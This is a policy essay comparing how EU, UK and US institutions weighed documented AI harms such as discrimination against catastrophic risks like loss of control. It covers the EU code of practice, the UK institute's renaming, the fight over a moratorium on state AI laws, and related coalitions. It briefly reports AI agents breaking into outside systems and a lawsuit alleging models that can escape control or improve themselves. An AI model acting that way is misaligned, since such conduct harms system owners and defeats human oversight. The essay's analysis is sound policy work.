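Two cases offer evidence on whether fear of catastrophe draws institutions' attention away from documented harms, because in each one people had to choose which AI risks to cover and publish their choice. Experts drafting a European Union code removed discrimination from the list of risks that makers of the most powerful models must always assess. The British government founded an institute to study risks ranging from bias to loss of control, and 15 months later announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

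### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems with a particular use, such as software that sorts job applications, and for general-purpose AI models. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic under the Act if it meets three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
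2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers.

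Discrimination can easily meet the second and third conditions. A chatbot could give women worse career advice in millions of conversations. The first condition is harder to meet, because much weaker models are biased too. Expert help with making a nerve agent meets it more easily, since weak models can't provide it. But the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, list harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models, so the text supports both a narrow and a broad reading.

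### Four versions of the list

The Act left the details to a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, chose independent experts to write the code. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused in July 2025.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
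|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the list, if large-scale and illegal |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A list of "selected" risks | Still on the list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | An example to consider |

Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* lists the original six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories had to base their risk assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*.

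The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, already thought the discrimination entry was too narrow. CDT (2024) argued that the word "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect small minorities, whom discrimination law exists to protect. It also objected to the word "illegal", because nobody yet knew how discrimination law applied to general-purpose AI.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) separated selected risks from additional ones that companies could consider. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* describes how the third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. That list also included risks to privacy and freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The four compulsory risks were cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological,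 radiological and nuclear weapons.

These four are the "specified systemic risks" in the final *Code of Practice* (2025). For each, a company must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. It must normally also bring in outside evaluators.

The company must also compile a wider list of possible risks, and it "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination and privacy. It then judges which of these risks are systemic. A company can therefore consider discrimination and dismiss it as not specific to the most advanced models, but it can't dismiss loss of control in this way. This treatment of discrimination is weaker than the first draft's but stronger than the third's, which let companies ignore discrimination altogether.

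The code gives documented harms a firmer place in its rules on serious incidents. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadlines cover a suicide to which a chatbot contributed as well as an attack like the one on Hugging Face. They are less useful for bias, which may be spread over thousands of slightly worse answers without producing an incident that anyone notices.

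### Objections and the case for a shorter list

When the third draft came out, CDT's Laura Lazaro Cabrera told Euronews (2025) that it confirmed "what many of us had feared", because companies could choose whether to deal with the most serious risks to fundamental rights. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organizations asked the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, not to abandon fundamental rights and the protection of children.

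CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, in which a systemic risk must be caused by high-impact capabilities. The experts wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had been "principally guided by the provisions in the AI Act" and had tried to simplify the code. The final version also gives more weight to risks that grow with a model's abilities, develop quickly or are hard to reverse. An engineered pandemic fits this description better than a biased chatbot, though the code also takes reach into account.

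The narrow reading is reasonable, but it didn't require the experts to exclude discrimination. Manipulation stayed on the list even though weak models can also write propaganda, because the experts defined it in terms of models that greatly improve someone's ability to persuade or deceive. They could have defined discrimination similarly. For example, an advanced model might infer a person's religion or illness from their writing and treat them worse because of it.

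Another defence of the shorter list is that other parts of the European Commission's *AI Act* cover discrimination. The Act classes software for hiring, credit scoring and exam marking as high-risk and sets stricter rules for these uses. A good practical argument for this approach is that an employer's hiring tool has a definite task and identifiable applicants, so an auditor can compare how it treats different groups. A model developer can't test every use that its customers will invent. But if a thousand companies build hiring tools on the same biased model, each has to find the same fault, and most can't retrain the model.

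### The delay to the rules on discrimination

The defence also depends on when the other rules apply. When the final code came out in July 2025, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months. The Council of the EU approved this law on 29 June 2026, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. It took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

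| Harm | EU rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping photographs to build a facial recognition database | Ban | February 2025 |
| Loss of control of an advanced model | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Ban | December 2026 |
| Biased software for hiring or credit | High-risk rules | December 2027 |
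| Faulty AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | High-risk rules | August 2028 |

For now, the defence is weak on hiring and credit. Job applicants still have older discrimination and data-protection laws, but the Commission calls existing law "insufficient" for the problems AI brings. The defence is stronger on the worst abuses. Long before the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models, it banned the kind of scraping Clearview did. The law that delayed the rules on hiring also introduced a ban concerning sexual images, one of the civil society groups' main concerns in March 2025.

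The delay came from late technical standards and politicians' wish to reduce costs for business, and had little to do with fear of extinction. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. They published the first in October 2026, and the rest are unfinished. On costs, Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) cites official talk of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes mostly bought time, so her criticism comes from the opposite direction to CDT's.

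### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

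OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face 12 days before these powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler contrasts the requests with the office's cooperative approach during the previous year. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, companies that build on the models, and members of the public with complaints.

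In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) advised companies on dividing responsibility for systemic risk among their staff. Someone has to oversee each risk, someone has to own it, others support and monitor the work, and others check that it is adequate. This could also help with discrimination, but only at companies that decide it is a systemic risk of their model.

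The authorities that will mostly enforce the high-risk rules are less prepared. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, Gao reports.

### Catastrophe, industry and the code

Attention to catastrophe may have displaced discrimination from the code. The final list is consistent with this explanation, since the experts kept the risks that most worry AI safety researchers and dropped others. Automated AI research also lost its separate entry, but it is included in the definition of loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired the working group on technical safeguards, although a different group handled risk assessment. The experts also took account of standards from AI safety institutes, so those institutes' priorities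 could influence European rules.

Industry pressure could have produced the same list. Model makers had their own workshops with the experts, and every compulsory risk adds to their costs. Their existing safety frameworks mostly covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so three of the four compulsory risks required little new work. The fourth, manipulation, stayed on the list, which is modest evidence that companies didn't get everything they wanted.

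The 336 responses to the second draft would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If companies asked the experts to remove discrimination and AI safety groups didn't, industry pressure would be the more likely cause. Until someone compares the responses, the most defensible conclusion is that a narrow legal reading suited both the companies and people worried about catastrophe. Lack of space is a poor explanation, since a fifth compulsory risk would have added only a few lines to the code.

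### The Bletchley summit

The British institute grew out of a dispute over the same priorities. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where most discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction. More than 100 trade unions, charities and experts had called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data organized the letter. The signatories argued that the summit concentrated on remote existential risks and excluded the workers and communities that AI was already affecting, such as people fired or unfairly profiled for a loan by an algorithm.

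Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a similar argument in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm cancels his health plan.

The objection to the agenda was fair, but the institute announced at the summit had a broader remit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists the institute's four areas as misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. The institute could test models but had no power to regulate them.

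The British institute did some work on bias. Its February 2024 progress report described a test in which a language model's career advice to a teenager changed with the parents' wealth.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

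Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change. His statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), described the new name as a better reflection of the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which explicitly mentioned bias. Kyle could be right that security had always received most of the institute's effort, but its official remit had clearly narrowed.

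Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called it "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners from several countries. It has also continued to study some of AI's effects on society. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the institute, published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed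 politics with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Misinformation remained a subject of the institute's research after the renaming, although bias was no longer in its remit.

### What happened to the work on bias

Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy). He didn't mention any staff, money or projects moving from the institute to the department.

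The challenge wasn't a replacement either. The government had launched it in October 2023, before the institute existed, with up to £400,000 for projects that tackle discrimination. The team that became the institute had started with £100 million, 250 times as much. The two sums had different purposes, and testing advanced models is expensive, but the challenge was too small to take over a national research programme on bias. The institute's responsibility for bias seems to have ended rather than moved elsewhere, though the department continued some smaller existing work.

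### Catastrophe, security and a change of government

The renaming is some evidence for the institutional version of the distraction hypothesis. The government said it was leaving out bias so that the institute could concentrate on "the most serious risks", which is the kind of ranking critics of AI safety fear. Citing the International AI Safety Report, Kyle also told Parliament that people must consider the possibility of danger from the models themselves.

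The timing makes other explanations more likely. Sunak's government included bias in the institute's remit when it founded the institute, at an early peak of public concern about extinction. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 removed bias from the remit. It presented the change as part of its plans for national security and economic growth, and announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day.

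Foreign policy may have mattered too. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. President Trump's administration was hostile to work on bias and misinformation, which it associated with censorship. That could explain why the British announcement mentioned bias and freedom of speech together, though Kyle did not give this reason.

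The institute's new priorities also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are documented harms. A government concerned with crime and national security would have good reason to include these along with weapons and cyberattacks, and to leave discrimination to another department. Fear of extinction would have given it little reason to set up a team for fraud and child sexual abuse.

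## The fight over American state AI laws and other joint action

Officials in Europe and Britain narrowed their duties on discrimination but kept loss of control among the risks they cover. The United States Congress considered a measure in 2025 that threatened rules on both issues, because it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Groups close to each research community campaigned together to defeat it.

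### The ten-year moratorium

Congress has passed very few laws on AI, so Americans depend mainly on their states for protection. State laws cover deepfakes, hiring software, companion chatbots and, more recently, the safety of the most advanced models. Federal law can override them, which lawyers call preemption.

On 14 May 2025 a House committee approved a budget provision that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws, with a few exemptions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger rules for advanced AI, quotes the provision as covering any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The last phrase made the ban very broad, because even a simple program that scores benefit claims is an automated decision system. The ban would have applied both to laws on biased hiring tools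 and to laws on testing models for dangerous abilities.

The measure was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and two White House technology advisers supported it. The main argument for it was that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. A company can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state could end up setting the rules for the whole country. But the provision included no federal protections to replace the state laws.

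In NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter of 19 May, about 140 organizations warned Congress of abuses ranging from unfair rents to help with making biological weapons. The signatories included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the service workers' union SEIU, and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Two research institutes prominent in AI ethics, Data & Society and Gebru's DAIR, also signed, as did ARI and Encode AI, which both campaign on catastrophic risk. The groups wrote that they were "united" on the preemption provision, though they expected to disagree about other parts of the budget.

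Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, worked in both communities. Students founded it in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerized risk scores, and it took up catastrophic risk later. Two days after the first letter, it and three child-safety and youth groups led another, with 77 organizations (Common Sense Media, 2025). In June, more than 50 civil rights organizations, including the NAACP, sent their own letter (Axios, *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*, 2025).

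### Why groups with different fears agreed

Opponents of the moratorium gave very different reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Data & Society on discrimination in government programs and the Teamsters union on harm to workers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a ten-year moratorium without a federal plan was far too blunt because AI might change the world within two years. The committee's second list, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, adds the Center for Democracy & Technology on risks to disabled people and the conservative Heritage Foundation on the rights of state legislatures.

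They could agree because each stood to lose a state law, and because blocking a bill requires much less agreement than writing one. Supporters of a new law have to agree on what it covers, who enforces it and what to give up if they are short of votes. The moratorium also offered none of them anything in return, so nobody had a reason to leave the coalition.

In explaining its position publicly, Encode AI cited deepfake pornography and fraud rather than catastrophe. This is slight evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because a group that worries about catastrophe was drawing attention to documented harms. But it may have chosen these examples because they were the most likely to persuade senators.

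### The Senate vote

The House passed the budget bill with the moratorium in it on 22 May. Senate rules keep most unrelated policy out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, argued that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws or risk losing their share of $42 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

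Cruz then made an offer that could have split the opposition. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* describes his deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect laws on child safety and privacy. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten and exempt some state laws. But a law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a law written for AI almost always burdens AI more than other software. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, opposed the new version, as did the NAACP and Data & Society. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

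The margin overstates senators' opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to fail. The coalition also had powerful allies, including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers divided almost equally between the parties. A Republican senator had more reason to listen to a Republican governor than to an AI research institute, so the two communities can claim only part of the credit.

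### Attempts from November 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025 House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, and President Trump called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). More than 250 organizations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), and Congress again declined to act. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC makes this argument and has contested every federal attempt at preemption since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

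Supporters of preemption organized too. In January, a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity (2026), which campaigns for limited government, asked Congress to temporarily override state AI laws so that companies would have clear and consistent rules.

The coalition faced its hardest test in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. AI safety groups had a reason to accept the bill, because they could have gained federal oversight of the companies they feared most by giving up state laws, some of which dealt with problems outside their main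 concerns.

The AI safety groups in the coalition did not accept the deal. Two weeks earlier, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute had joined teachers, disability groups and parents in urging Trahan to reject any preemption (Tech Oversight Project (2026)). After the draft appeared, ARI and Encode AI gathered petitions in Trahan's home state with Demand Progress and the consumer group Public Citizen, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* reports that more than 130 organizations signed a letter against the bill.

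This is better evidence of cooperation than the 2025 campaign, because the AI safety groups had something to gain by leaving. But they may have refused for their own reasons. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A more generous offer might have divided the coalition.

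In July Obernolte and Trahan tried again with the FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December Trahan had revised it to keep stronger state laws in place. The campaign may have persuaded her, but Democrats had also won both houses of Congress in November, so she had less need to bargain with Republicans.

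### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. The four are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Their case has three main parts:

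1. The plaintiffs have suffered a loss. The law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI models, as Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports.
2. The companies' practices are unlawful. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five: letting AI improve itself, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape control. The plaintiffs also call the conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with public health, safety or the use of property.
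3. The companies know the danger and have no reliable way to prevent it, so a court has to stop them.

The plaintiffs take much of their evidence for the third part from company leaders. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a November stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers in product cases usually search internal documents for proof that a company knew its product was dangerous, but these statements were public.

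The claim about hacking has the firmest basis, because AI agents have broken into outside systems and existing law forbids unauthorized access. No statute forbids building a machine as intelligent as a person, so the plaintiffs must persuade the court that the attempt itself is an unfair practice or a nuisance. The warnings help show that the companies foresaw a danger, but they don't establish how large it is. A judge who accepted only the hacking claim could order better isolation of tests and let development continue. California courts can also decline to use this law when a case would require them to decide complex policy questions that they think belong to the legislature. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

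The suit uses existing law, a remedy Gebru favours, against the danger that most worries AI safety researchers. After describing the companies' predictions of superhuman AI, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Gebru would probably object to that sentence, because she thinks the companies market faulty products as superintelligent. No AI ethics research institute is among the plaintiffs.

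State governments have made similar demands in cases about harm to users. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The motion is pending, and OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The eight states that sued in October want financial penalties. They also want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

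### California's SB 1047

Cooperation had been much weaker in 2024, when California considered SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued if a model caused critical harm, such as at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

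| Supported SB 1047 | Opposed or criticized it |
|---|---|
| Its sponsors: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | The AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng |
| The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women | Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which promote open models |
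| Elon Musk | The Democratic members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren |

Anthropic wrote, after the legislature had weakened the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

A union and a women's group took the AI safety side, so the division did not exactly match the one between the two communities. But arguments familiar from AI ethics were important to the opposition. Lofgren complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by whether anyone used them for critical decisions.

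Defeating SB 1047 did little for people harmed by automated decisions. A separate California bill against discrimination by automated decision tools had failed a month earlier. Lofgren's criticism described SB 1047 fairly, but it was a better argument for passing both bills than for rejecting SB 1047.

In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which kept incident reporting but dropped the compulsory outside audits. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from the state, describes it as basic transparency and safety requirements for the largest companies, and notes that leading AI companies support the approach. By the time SB 53 passed, Mozilla, the National Organization for Women and Encode had all signed the May letter against the moratorium on state AI laws, even though they had disagreed about how California should regulate AI.

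### The slowdown calls of September 2026

The company leaders' September 2026 calls for a slowdown did even less to unite the communities. Critics saw the calls as a distraction or an attempt at regulatory capture. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that subscribers sued the four companies over an alleged illegal agreement to slow development.

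AI safety groups did not always side with the AI companies. On 16 September, 20 organizations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October, and AI safety advocates attacked it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

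Consumer and democracy groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause signed the September letter, but the NAACP, the Leadership Conference, Data & Society and DAIR did not. They may not have been asked, but the letter's emphasis on "plausibly existential risks" would have made it harder for some of them to sign.

AI safety groups have supported AI ethics groups' causes more readily than the reverse. In spring 2026 more than 40 organizations asked Congress to protect workers from discrimination, surveillance and economic insecurity. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the Leadership Conference and Data & Society as well as ARI, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute. They wanted federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add stronger rules. An AI safety group can easily sign such a letter, because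 few people doubt that workplace discrimination exists. Signing a letter about extinction is harder for an AI ethics group, because many of its members reject the letter's central claim.

### The federal bills of late 2026

In September 2026 the full House had not yet voted on any of the 11 AI bills that its committees had passed that summer, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that lawmakers had put forward by December. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

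| Bill | What it offers people worried about loss of control | What it offers people worried about documented harms |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Testing by independent organizations, but no binding federal safety standards | State protections stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent testing, and government approval before any advanced model's release | State protections stay in force |
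| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government testers inside companies, binding standards and possible limits on the pace of development | State protections stay in force, and developers are liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The second column is much fuller than the third. All three bills concern the most advanced models, so they would do little about police face searches or landlords' rent software. They accommodate AI ethics mainly by leaving such matters to the states, which helps people only in states that act. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would suit a company like Hugging Face, but "third parties" may not include a chatbot's own users. If it doesn't, families like the Raines would still depend on product liability.

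Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once. If the act became law in June 2027, companies would not face the main rules until December 2028.

### Policies with support from both communities

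Four policies have repeatedly attracted people from both communities, usually for different reasons.

| Policy | Typical aim in AI ethics | Typical aim in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Show whose data a company used and whom its system affects | Show what a model can do and how the company tested it |
| Outside audits | Find unequal treatment | Find dangerous abilities or unintended aims |
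| Incident reporting | Bring injuries to light that victims can't prove alone | Reveal small failures before a larger one |
| Liability | Compensate people already hurt | Make companies hold back risky models |

In these cases, the two communities agreed on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it, as Stix and Maas had recommended in 2021. Such agreements work best when one measure serves both communities' aims. Even the Trump administration has accepted part of the idea. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. But auditors whom a company chooses and pays may be reluctant to report problems, whether they concern bias or loss of control.

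Licensing, pauses and limits on open models have been more divisive, mainly because critics expect them to protect large companies from competition or do little about documented harms. Opposition to pauses has weakened, since Public Citizen, an established consumer group, is now asking a court for one.

People's different reasons for supporting a popular policy also matter when lawmakers write its details. SB 1047's $500 million threshold made sense for catastrophes. Angela Lipps, who spent about six months in jail after a false facial recognition match, is suing for $10 million, so a law that used the same threshold to define reportable incidents would exclude her case.
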